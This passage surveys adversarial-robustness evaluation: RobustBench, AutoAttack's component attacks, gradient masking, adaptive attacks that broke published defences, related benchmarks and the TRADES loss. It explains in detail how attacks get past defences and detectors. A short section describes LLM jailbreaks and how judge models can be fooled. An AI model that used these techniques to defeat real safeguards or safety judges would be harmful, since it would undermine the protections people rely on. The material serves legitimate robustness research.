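| Extra data | Yes | Training used real images from outside CIFAR-10 |
| Architecture | WideResNet-70-16 | Type and size of network |
| Venue | Preprint, March 2021 | Where the paper appeared |

The two robust accuracies differ by 0.02 points, or two of the 10,000 test images. The researchers who trained this network ran another attack, MultiTargeted, in addition to AutoAttack, and it fooled the network on those two images. RobustBench ranks networks by the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest upper bound and therefore the most informative. Row 2 has a higher accuracy under AutoAttack than row 1 (75.28% against 73.71%) but ranks below it because a different attack reduced row 2's accuracy to 73.10%.

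The extra-data mark matters because training on more images clearly improves both clean and robust accuracy, but it covers only real photographs. Row 17 comes from the same paper as row 11 and has the same architecture, but it has no mark because its training used a million generated images instead of extra photographs. Its clean accuracy is 88.54% and its robust accuracy is 64.20%. Six of the top ten rows have no mark, and all six used between 20 million and 300 million generated images. The highest row with no additional images, real or generated, is row 38, whose robust accuracy of 58.09% is 15.6 points below that of row 1. Readers who want to compare training methods rather than amounts of data therefore have to check the notes as well as the mark. RobustBench also applies the mark unevenly. Rows 2 and 7 have it, although each adds one operation to a network that is listed without the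 mark in another row.

AutoAttack issues a warning when its fourth attack, Square Attack, lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the three gradient-based attacks reached. Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help, using only the network's output. It has less information than the gradient-based attacks, so it should do worse. If it still finds adversarial examples that they missed, the gradients are probably misleading. Croce and colleagues added the warning after seeing a gap of more than 10 points on one network.

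In April 2026, two of the 99 rows had the flag, and 32, mostly older ones, had "unknown" in that column. The absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a row's figure is reliable. Rows 2 and 7 have no flag, but other attacks reduced their accuracy to 2.2 and 3.1 points below the AutoAttack figures. The flag detects cases where random search beats the gradient attacks, so it can miss defences that defeat both.

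### The Model Zoo

Many of the networks can be downloaded from a collection called the Model Zoo. Users can load a network by name with two lines of code. In May 2026 the collection held 75 of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ table, along with smaller sets for the other tables. The rest are missing because nobody has added them yet or because their authors prefer to keep them out.

The Model Zoo was meant partly for people who design attacks, who had become used to testing them on the same two networks, from Mądry and colleagues and the TRADES paper. When Croce and colleagues compared attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the best two differed by only 0.03 points. A new attack could gain such a margin by fitting the quirks of one network. Testing on dozens of networks makes this much less likely. The collection also makes it easy to measure other properties of robust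 networks, such as how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

### Common corruptions

RobustBench has separate tables for damage that no attacker chose. They use 15 kinds of corruption, among them noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The score is the plain average over all 75 combinations:

corruption accuracy = (1/75) · Σ over types c and severities s of accuracy(c, s)

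RobustBench defines robust accuracy on corruptions as an average rather than a minimum, so a network can score well and still fail badly on one type of corruption.

The standard model reaches 73.46% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and the best entry in the corruption table reaches 92.78%. That entry also has higher clean accuracy, at 96.56% compared with the standard model's 94.78%. Adversarial training usually improves accuracy on corrupted images too, as with the network in row 11, which reaches 82.82%. But it can hurt on particular corruptions. In an example from Croce and colleagues with the thickest fog, the standard model classified 74.4% of 1,000 images correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 scores 36.09% over all corruptions, slightly less than the 39.48% of a standard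 ResNet-50.

### The state of the tables

RobustBench costs very little to run. GitHub hosts the website and code for free, and the evaluations run on the research groups' own GPUs. When Croce and colleagues described the project, the stored networks took up 24 gigabytes on a storage plan that cost two dollars a month. The ℓ∞ table for CIFAR-10 had 63 entries then, and in April 2026 it had 98 defended networks and the standard model.

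As of May 2026, RobustBench's newest entries dated from 2024, and the project's description had the same three restrictions and the same top ten. The latest news item was from May 2022, when Croce and colleagues added ImageNet corruptions that account for the scene's three-dimensional layout. The last recorded change to the code dates from about March 2025. Croce and colleagues had written that a leaderboard is useful only if it reflects the latest advances. Row 1 is the best network that anyone has submitted, so a better one may exist elsewhere.

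### Objections to the rules

The restrictions exclude whole families of defences. In diffusion purification, for example, a generative model adds noise to the image and then removes it, in the hope of removing the attacker's change too, before an ordinary network classifies the result. The noise makes the output random, and backpropagating through the many denoising steps takes a lot of computation. Croce and colleagues concede that their rules could discourage research on such methods, and promise to relax them when a reliable standard test exists.

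Later work has so far supported their caution about purification. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate robustness, Kassis and colleagues broke diffusion purification in 2025 by computing its gradients correctly and sampling its randomness properly. Their attack worked even when the defense took a majority vote over several purified versions of the image. Earlier tests had overstated the defense's robustness because they used approximate gradients and too few random draws.

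The argument does not apply to every random defence. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, and a proof guarantees that the result holds within a certain distance of the original. RobustBench acknowledges that provable defences can improve robustness even when they break its rules. It accepts provably robust networks that follow the rules, such as the one in row 92, but refers readers to other work for methods designed for proofs.

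Another objection concerns the choice of norms. Croce and colleagues largely agree with Carlini and colleagues that small ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes serve as a minimum test. They consider such attacks realistic when an attacker can submit a digital image directly, for example to evade an ad blocker or copyright filter, and say that physical-world attacks are usually much more complicated. They planned to add tables for adversarial patches, for several norms at once and for attacks unseen in training, but by May 2026 the benchmark still had tables only for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and corruptions.

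Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that AutoAttack is unrealistic because it is easy to detect. They attacked undefended WideResNet-28-10 networks, then trained a simple detector on the altered images. The detector breaks each image into its spatial frequencies with a Fourier transform and passes the result to a standard classifier, such as a random forest. The paper reports the share of images that both fooled the network and escaped the detector. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack at 8/255 fooled the network on every image, but the random forest caught all of them, so this share was 0%. It was 53.3% for DeepFool and 42.7% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, both of which look for the smallest change that fools the network.

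The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence against RobustBench. First, Lorenz and colleagues did not test a network with adversarial training, which an attacker can fool only with larger changes. Tiny changes are enough to fool an undefended network, so attacks that minimise the change leave few traces. Second, their attacks did not try to avoid the detector, as an attacker who knew about it would. They did repeat the experiment with smaller values of ε and found that AutoAttack still did poorly against detection. The results are a reason to combine robust networks with detectors, but they leave open whether the ranking of the networks is right.

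Lorenz and colleagues also doubt that results on 32-by-32-pixel images carry over to larger ones. When they moved from 32-pixel to 64-pixel versions of ImageNet, the share of AutoAttack images that the random forest failed to detect fell from 11.0% to 4.3%. That result concerns detection, and the RobustBench tables give more direct evidence about robustness. The method in row 4 of the CIFAR-10 table ranks only 17th on ImageNet, where large transformers and modern convolutional networks fill the top places. A high rank on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor guide to rank on ImageNet, although the two entries also use networks of different sizes.

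*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) took the criticism further and replaced AutoAttack with two weaker attacks, FGSM and PGD. It studied many properties of image classifiers, most of them without adversarial training, and AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all of these to below 10%. The weaker attacks left larger differences between networks. This may be practical for ranking ordinary classifiers, but a difference that appears only under a weak attack may reflect how well the attack works on each network rather than how robust the network is. Two training set-ups improved robustness under the weaker attacks but not under AutoAttack, and these differences were not statistically significant.

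### MultiRobustBench and OODRobustBench

Two later benchmarks widen the test instead of changing the attack. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. Besides three norms, the attacks shift colours, move pixels slightly, bend the image elastically or exploit JPEG compression. Raw accuracies are hard to compare across attacks of different difficulty, so each network gets a score relative to a specialist:

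score = 100 × (accuracy of the network under the attack) / (accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack)

A network that reaches 40% accuracy where the specialist reaches 50% scores 80. The best network averaged 67.76 over all 180 attacks. When Dai and colleagues took each network's lowest score instead, the best result was 3.30. That means an accuracy of at most 3.3%, while random guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time. The three networks with the highest worst-case scores also had the lowest clean accuracies, around 72%.

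Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. Averaged over strengths, no network scored above 38.48 against elastic bending. Larger networks usually help in ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training, but in further experiments by Dai and colleagues, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Dai and colleagues suspect that the larger networks overfit to the training attacks. The benchmark widens the range of attacks but not of defences, because it keeps RobustBench's three restrictions.

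*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests 706 robust networks under two kinds of out-of-distribution (OOD) change. In the first, the attack stays the same but the photographs come from other collections with the same classes, or from the original test set with noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage added. In the second, the photographs stay the same but the network faces an attack it did not train on. AutoAttack would have taken too long for so many tests, so Li and colleagues used MM5, which gives similar results in about a thirtieth of the time.

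Averaged over both kinds of change, robust accuracy fell by 18 points for ℓ∞ networks on CIFAR-10, 31 points for ℓ2 networks on CIFAR-10 and 24 points for ℓ∞ networks on ImageNet. A few of the CIFAR-10 results for ℓ∞ show how differently networks coped:

| Method | Usual test | New photographs | New attacks | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million generated images | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 1 → 2 |
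| Adaptive smoothing | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 2 → 1 |
| Helper-based training | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 22 → 57 |
| TRADES | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% | 76 → 99 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 70 → 3 |

Most networks kept roughly the same rank, and robustness on the usual test was a good, nearly linear predictor of robustness on new photographs. Croce and colleagues had found the same pattern in three collections of changed photographs, and OODRobustBench confirmed it on far more networks and changes. But helper-based training fell 35 places, partly because its robust accuracy dropped by 46 points when Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the photographs, while the average network lost 9.

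Robustness to ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes poorly predicted robustness to attacks outside those norms, such as shifts in colour or position. Li and colleagues extended the linear trends to estimate that existing methods could reach at most 43% robust accuracy on new photographs for ImageNet. Extra data and larger networks, which account for much of the progress in the RobustBench tables, gave little or no benefit beyond those trends.

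## AutoAttack and the entries it overrated

AutoAttack's figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. For most of the 99 CIFAR-10 rows in the April 2026 table, nobody has lowered them by even half a point, but in four rows later attacks lowered the figure by 2.2 to 11.1 points. Each of those four networks contains an unusual component that interferes with gradient-based attacks, the same problem that caused most defences published before AutoAttack to fail.

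### Gradient masking

When a network masks its gradients, PGD has no useful direction to follow, so the network looks robust when it is not. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that were claimed to withstand an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

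Each attack got around one cause of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA for steps without a usable derivative, such as rounding, and for random defences they averaged the gradient over many draws. Gradients can vanish or explode when a defence runs a long loop, so they rewrote the problem to search without differentiating through the loop.

After these attacks, the six broken defences classified between 0% and 9% of the images correctly. Defense-GAN still classified 55% of handwritten digits correctly. The two defences that did not rely on masking, Mądry and colleagues' network and a variant that adds adversarial images made with a previously trained network, both train on adversarial examples.

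Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack that uses only the network's outputs does better than one that uses its gradients.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random sampling around an image finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger ε does not make the attack succeed more often.

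None of these should happen if the gradient attack works properly. With no limit on the change, an attacker could replace a picture of a ship with a picture of a frog. But a network can mask its gradients and show none of these signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add random noise.

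### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed to break a particular defence. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To test whether these evaluations were reliable, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke them all using well-known techniques. Many of the original papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

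One of the thirteen defenses tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to the image and measuring how much the class scores change, which should be much more for an adversarial image than for an ordinary one. Its reported detection rate was 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that PGD produces images that the network classifies with abnormally high confidence, while attacks that look for the smallest change produce images right beside the decision boundary. Either property makes the images detectable. So they used PGD to make the altered image's scores match those of an ordinary photograph from another class. The detector caught 17% of these images, or 10% when it used ten sources of noise. Once they also averaged over the noise during the attack, it caught none, and every image still fooled the classifier.

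Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Six years later, in 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* took a similar view, describing a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break newly proposed defences, starting with ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner evaded. It counts adversarial training among the few survivors, but notes that the method scales poorly with model size and does not carry over from one threat model to another.

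### Auto-PGD

AutoAttack appeared a month after Tramèr and colleagues' paper. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence and did not claim that it could replace adaptive attacks. They also removed the settings that researchers most often got wrong.

The step size is one of them. PGD with large steps jumps back and forth across a peak of the loss, and with small steps it may stop far from any peak. Auto-PGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, changes the step size as it goes:

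1. Start with a step of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. At ε = 8/255 this is 16 on the 0-to-255 scale.
2. At each step, combine three quarters of the new movement with a quarter of the previous one.
3. In a run of 100 steps, stop to check progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
4. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Halve it also if the step size stayed the same at the last check and the best loss has not improved since.
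5. After halving, go back to the best point found so far and continue from there.

The step size stays at 16 only if at least 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss. This long early stretch lets the attack explore the whole range, and the later checks come closer together so that it can settle on a peak.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 defended networks. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks, but the gain was modest. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the most reliable ordinary version. Changing the loss had a much larger effect, lowering the average to 48.53%.

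### A loss that ignores scale

Cross-entropy can fail because of the way computers store numbers. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Softmax turns these scores, also called logits, into probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the three scores:

∇ₓ L = −(1 − 0.867) · ∇z₁ + 0.117 · ∇z₂ + 0.016 · ∇z₃

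Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the network's predictions, because the scores stay in the same order. But the probability of the second class is now about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, which is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer stores the two small probabilities as 0 and the large one as 1, so every weight in the sum becomes 0, and so does the gradient. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so it could work with a tiny gradient but not with one that is exactly zero.

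Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio, or logit-ratio loss. If z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores and y is the correct class, the loss is

DLR = −(z_y − largest score of any other class) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

For the scores 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. For 500, 300 and 100, it is also −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100) = −0.5. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the image is classified correctly and becomes positive only when it is misclassified. If an attack moves the scores to 4, 5 and 1, for example, the loss is 0.25. The denominator uses the third-largest score because the second-largest would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified image, so the attack would have no gradient to follow.

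This failure occurred in Croce and Hein's tests of a network from the 2019 paper *Controlling Neural Level Sets*. The network has a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered this only to 79.67%, so the network seemed almost immune, but the logit-ratio loss lowered it to 41.16%. Dividing the scores by a constant also made ordinary PGD work much better.

### FAB, Square Attack and the order of attacks

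AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD first with cross-entropy and then with the logit-ratio loss. The second run targets nine wrong classes in turn, which are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10 and the nine with the highest scores on datasets with more classes.

The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, rather than maximising a loss within a fixed range. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and one wrong class as flat and moves towards it. If the smallest change it finds is no larger than ε, the image is not robust. The last attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes per image.

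AutoAttack runs each of its four attacks only on the images that survived the previous ones. This saves computing time without making the test easier, because an image counts as robust only if it survives all four.

Croce and Hein ran the four attacks separately as well as together. These are the accuracies that each left on four CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | Cross-entropy | Logit ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
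|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Neural level sets | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The three gradient-based attacks gave similar robust accuracies for Mądry and colleagues' network, but at least one attack failed badly on each of the others. FAB did not fool k-Winners-Take-All on any image, leaving its accuracy at the clean figure of 79.28%, while Square Attack was more effective against this network than all three gradient-based attacks. A researcher who had run only one of the four attacks could have overestimated robust accuracy by 60 percentage points.

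### Re-evaluating published defences

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them and one 0.03 points higher for the other. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. In nine further tests on randomised networks, AutoAttack's figure was always lower than the original, by more than 8 points in eight tests and more than 10 points in seven. In one of these tests, robust accuracy fell from 47.6% to 9.92%.

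Adversarial interpolation reported 68.7% robust accuracy, which would still have put it eighth in the CIFAR-10 table of April 2026. Under AutoAttack its robust accuracy is 36.45%, and it is in row 89. That is ten places below Mądry and colleagues' network, which it had seemed to beat easily. Several other defences that claimed record robustness also proved weaker than that network.

### k-Winners-Take-All

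In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) set out to destroy the gradient. They accepted that adversarial examples would exist and tried to make them hard to find. They replaced ReLU units, which act on each value separately, with an activation function that keeps the k largest values in a layer's output and sets the rest to zero.

When k is 1 and a layer has the outputs 2.00, 1.99 and 0.30, only the first value passes through. If a tiny change to the image raises the second value to 2.01, the second passes through instead and the first becomes zero. The next layer may treat these two values very differently, so the output can jump. In a deep network such jumps surround every image, and an attacker can't use a gradient computed on one side of a jump to predict the output on the other side.

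Xiao and colleagues reported gains in every setting they tried. Under their strongest attack, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 43.6% accuracy when it used ReLU units and 50.7% when it used k-Winners-Take-All. For attacks without access to the network's internals, they used adversarial examples made with other networks and did not try attacks that query the network's scores.

Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss close to a test image and found flat stretches broken by sudden jumps. The gradient was correct only within each stretch, so at each step they averaged it over 20,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the jumps. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0% for the normally trained ResNet-18 and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The new activation had therefore made adversarial training much worse. A network learns little from adversarial training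 if the training attack cannot find adversarial examples.

RobustBench lists a different network from the same work, a DenseNet-121. The paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy for it, and AutoAttack gave 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, the figure fell to 7.40%. The result on the ResNet-18 suggests that an attack built for this activation would bring it close to zero.

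### The Stable Neural ODE entry

A neural ODE replaces some of a network's layers with a differential equation. The equation sets how an image's features change over time, and the output is their final state. In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kang (2021) trains the equation to have stable resting points, so that features that start close together end in the same state. The neural ODE goes at the end of an existing network and is meant to reduce the effect of small disturbances.

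The simplest equation of this kind is dz/dt = −(z − 2), which pulls every value towards 2. After 5 units of time, values that start at 2.3 and 2.5 reach 2.002 and 2.003, so their difference shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.001. The gradient that an attacker computes through the equation shrinks by the same factor, about 150. The network is still vulnerable, because a classifier needs different resting points for different classes, and an attacker who changes the features enough before they reach the equation can send them to the wrong one.

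The entry in row 16, which uses the network from row 11 as its base, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adding adversarial images computed on the base network alone, ignoring the equation, reduced its robust accuracy to 64.20%. Some of these images fooled the full network where AutoAttack had failed, even though AutoAttack used more information about that network. This is one of the signs of gradient masking.

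The base network has a robust accuracy of 66.56%, 2.4 points higher than the entry that was meant to improve it. The entry's clean accuracy is 93.73%, 1.5 points higher than the base network's. The Stable Neural ODE and k-Winners-Take-All are the two rows that have RobustBench's reliability warning.

### MeanSparse

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, add an operation to an adversarially trained network. They pass the training images through the network once and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every channel (the values that one filter produces). Before each activation function, the network then replaces any value within α · σ of its channel's mean with that mean.

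If a channel has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and α is 0.25, every value between 0.9 and 1.1 becomes 1.0 and all other values stay the same. Amini and colleagues reason that values near the mean are so common that they carry little information, but an attacker can still exploit small changes to them. Blocking those changes should limit the attacker somewhat while barely reducing clean accuracy. In their tests, clean accuracy did stay nearly the same.

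But the operation is flat around the mean, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues add the operation after training for this reason, since a network could not learn through it. The zero gradient hinders an attacker in the same way. A change to the image that moves a value from 1.08 to 1.12 affects the next layer, but the gradient at 1.08 is still zero.

RobustBench therefore also reports Auto-PGD with BPDA, which gives the flat steps a usable gradient. The table shows the three MeanSparse entries for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under ℓ∞ attacks. The last two columns give the robust accuracy with MeanSparse added:

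| Base network | Base alone | AutoAttack | With BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The base network in the first line, a very large network adversarially trained on generated images, tops the CIFAR-10 table. In all three cases, robust accuracy was one to two points above the base network's when measured with AutoAttack, but below it when measured with BPDA. Amini and colleagues had presented the rise from 71.07% to 72.08% as a new record.

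These results leave no evidence that MeanSparse improves robustness, but they do not prove that it makes networks less robust. The networks with MeanSparse faced more attacks than the base networks, and additional attacks can only lower measured robustness. That alone might explain the differences of 0.4 and 0.6 points, but the drop of 2.1 points in the middle line is harder to explain this way.

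### Small leads at the top

AutoAttack is hard to improve on for ordinary adversarially trained networks. Adding the MultiTargeted attack lowered the robust accuracy of eleven CIFAR-10 entries by 0.01 to 0.13 points. On CIFAR-100, according to RobustBench, a 2024 attack called MALT lowered two entries by 0.01 and 0.06 points. If two such networks differ by a full point, a stronger attack is unlikely to reverse their order.

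A lead of one or two points means much less when it comes from an added component. MeanSparse would rank first on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by AutoAttack alone, and its networks have no reliability warning.

How researchers choose settings adds to the problem. Amini and colleagues searched for the α that gave the highest robust accuracy without hurting clean accuracy. If such a search uses a gradient-based attack, it may pick the α that best hides the gradients. The same could happen across the field if many groups try small changes and submit whichever scores highest under a fixed attack. Croce and colleagues foresaw that new defences might adapt too closely to AutoAttack, so they invited others to submit stronger attacks. This helps only with entries that somebody attacks. If the two robust accuracies in a leaderboard row are the same, other attacks may have failed or nobody may have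 tried any.

### A 2026 claim of robustness without adversarial training

A network never trained on adversarial images seemed to beat every entry in the CIFAR-10 table. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.81% clean accuracy and 76.63% robust accuracy at 8/255, 2.9 points above row 1. On CIFAR-100 it reports 50.44% robust accuracy, compared with 42.66% for the best RobustBench entry.

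The network represents features as oscillators, which are rotating arrows that pull their neighbours towards a common direction. If an attack disturbs a few arrows, the others should pull them back. The network first learns without labels, by predicting one altered view of an image from another, and then trains on labelled images in the ordinary way.

The arrows start in random positions, which makes the network's output random, so RobustBench's rules would exclude it. Habibi and colleagues used the variant of AutoAttack for random defences, averaging each gradient over 20 draws. Croce and Hein's version of this variant leaves out FAB and the runs aimed at particular classes. Habibi and colleagues say their results are not directly comparable with those on RobustBench.

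One of their own tests already gives a lower figure than the 73.71% in row 1. They made adversarial images with PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 and showed them to the oscillator network, which classified 70.59% correctly. Robust accuracy counts only images that the network classifies correctly under every attack, so it is at most about 70.6%. The attack was probably not strong, because a ResNet-50 has a very different design and, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, such transferred attacks depend heavily on how closely the substitute resembles the target.

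Habibi and colleagues also offer evidence against gradient masking. Accuracy under PGD fell steadily from 79.80% after 10 steps to 76.10% after 100. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left accuracy at 81.81%, so it was weaker than the gradient attacks, as expected without masking. But the transferred images were more effective than the gradient attacks, which is evidence of masking. Popovic and colleagues also warned that passing some of these checks means less for a random network.

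When each arrow can turn in four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rises to 92.06% and robust accuracy drops to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness needs tightly coupled oscillators. The same drop would be expected if the two-dimensional version only made the gradients less useful to an attacker. An adaptive attack on the oscillators could distinguish these explanations, but until someone runs one, the 76.63% measures only how well the network resists one particular test.

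### Evaluation beyond image classifiers

AutoAttack needs a correct label for each image, a limit on how much the image can change, a loss it can maximise, and a fixed network that anyone can download. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that research on attacks against large language models no longer has most of these, and that progress there is even harder to measure. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who broke many of the image defences, co-wrote the paper.

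One of their cases is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards. Nobody has a formal definition of harmful text, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge the output. The judge can be wrong, and attackers can fool it. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still fail on the prompts that the judge gets wrong.

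Language models also have no natural equivalent of ε. An altered photograph of a cat has to stay close to the original, because a classifier makes no mistake if the attack replaces the cat with a dog and it answers "dog". A language model should never produce harmful text, whatever the prompt, so the attacker may use any input. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model. Gradients help less because text consists of separate words and can't be changed by tiny amounts. Automatic attacks outperform people against image classifiers, but Rando and colleagues report that people still find the worst inputs for language models more reliably than programs do.

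Rando and colleagues consider seven possible obstacles in six research areas and find that the difficulty varies. Attacks that corrupt the training data face all seven, but tests of whether a model's training data included a particular text face only three. One of those three is reproducibility. Many widely used models run on their developers' servers and can be updated without notice. An attack that works one month may fail the next, and outside researchers cannot tell whether the model became more robust or its developer blocked that one attack.

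## TRADES: choosing between clean and robust accuracy

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, trained a network with a loss they named TRADES. The loss has one term for the clean image and another for how much an attack can change the prediction, and a number, β, sets the balance between them. Mądry and colleagues' objective uses only the worst altered version of each image. In the April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, the TRADES network (row 67) has a robust accuracy of 53.08%, nine points higher than Mądry and colleagues' network (row 79), and a clean accuracy of 84.92%, 2.2 points lower. Both networks have the WideResNet-34-10 architecture and were trained without extra images.

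### Natural error and boundary error

A network can fail under attack because it already gets the clean image wrong. It can also get the clean image right but with the image so close to the decision boundary, where the prediction changes, that a permitted change carries it across. Zhang and colleagues name the shares of such images natural error and boundary error, and the two add up:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

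Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy, and robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. Boundary error is therefore the gap between clean and robust accuracy, which anyone can compute from a row of the table:

| Network | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 5.22% | 94.78% | 100.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 12.86% | 43.10% | 55.96% |
| TRADES | 15.08% | 31.84% | 46.92% |
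| Row 1 | 6.32% | 19.97% | 26.29% |

TRADES has 2.2 points more natural error than Mądry and colleagues' network and 11.3 points less boundary error. RobustBench notes that row 67 uses a limit of 0.031, about 7.9/255, so its attacker can change the image very slightly less. Row 1, a much larger network trained with 300 million generated images, does better on both errors, so reducing one does not require increasing the other.

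In some problems, the classifier with the best clean accuracy is not the most robust. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which x is a single number between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε. With ε = 0.1 there are ten stripes. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but every point lies within 0.1 of a stripe with the other label, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the points, but no change can alter its answer, so its robust error is only 50%. This example is harsher than image classification because a permitted change can move a point to where the other label is correct. A toy problem by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues addresses whether the conflict is unavoidable when the true label stays the same.

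### The TRADES loss

For one image x with label y, the loss is

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x. Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ where later papers write β.

The clean term, L(θ, x, y), is the ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered image, and training lowers it to reduce natural error. The stability term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another:

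KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ · ln(pₖ / qₖ)

The divergence is zero when the two lists of probabilities are the same. Suppose a network gives a clean photograph of a ship probabilities of 0.9 for "ship" and 0.1 for "frog", and the worst permitted change to the image changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The clean term is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226, so with β = 6 the loss is 0.105 + 6 × 0.226 ≈ 1.46. If the worst change instead gives 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is 0.794 and the loss is 4.87. Training on this loss pushes the decision boundary away from the image.

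The stability term does not use the label y. If the network classifies a ship as a frog with the same probabilities under every permitted change, the ship adds nothing to this term, and only the clean term pushes the network towards the right answer. A very large β therefore favours a network that gives every image the same prediction, like the always-positive classifier in the stripes example. A β near zero gives ordinary training. Because the stability term needs no label, researchers can also compute it on unlabelled photographs.

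Zhang and colleagues find the worst change with PGD, but their attack raises the divergence from p(x) instead of the cross-entropy loss. For CIFAR-10 it takes ten steps of 0.007, about 1.8 on the 0-to-255 scale. It starts at x plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at x itself, where the gradient is also zero and gives no direction for the first step. The TRADES attack looks for the change that alters the prediction most, whether or not the prediction was correct, while Mądry and colleagues' attack looks for the change that makes the correct label least likely.

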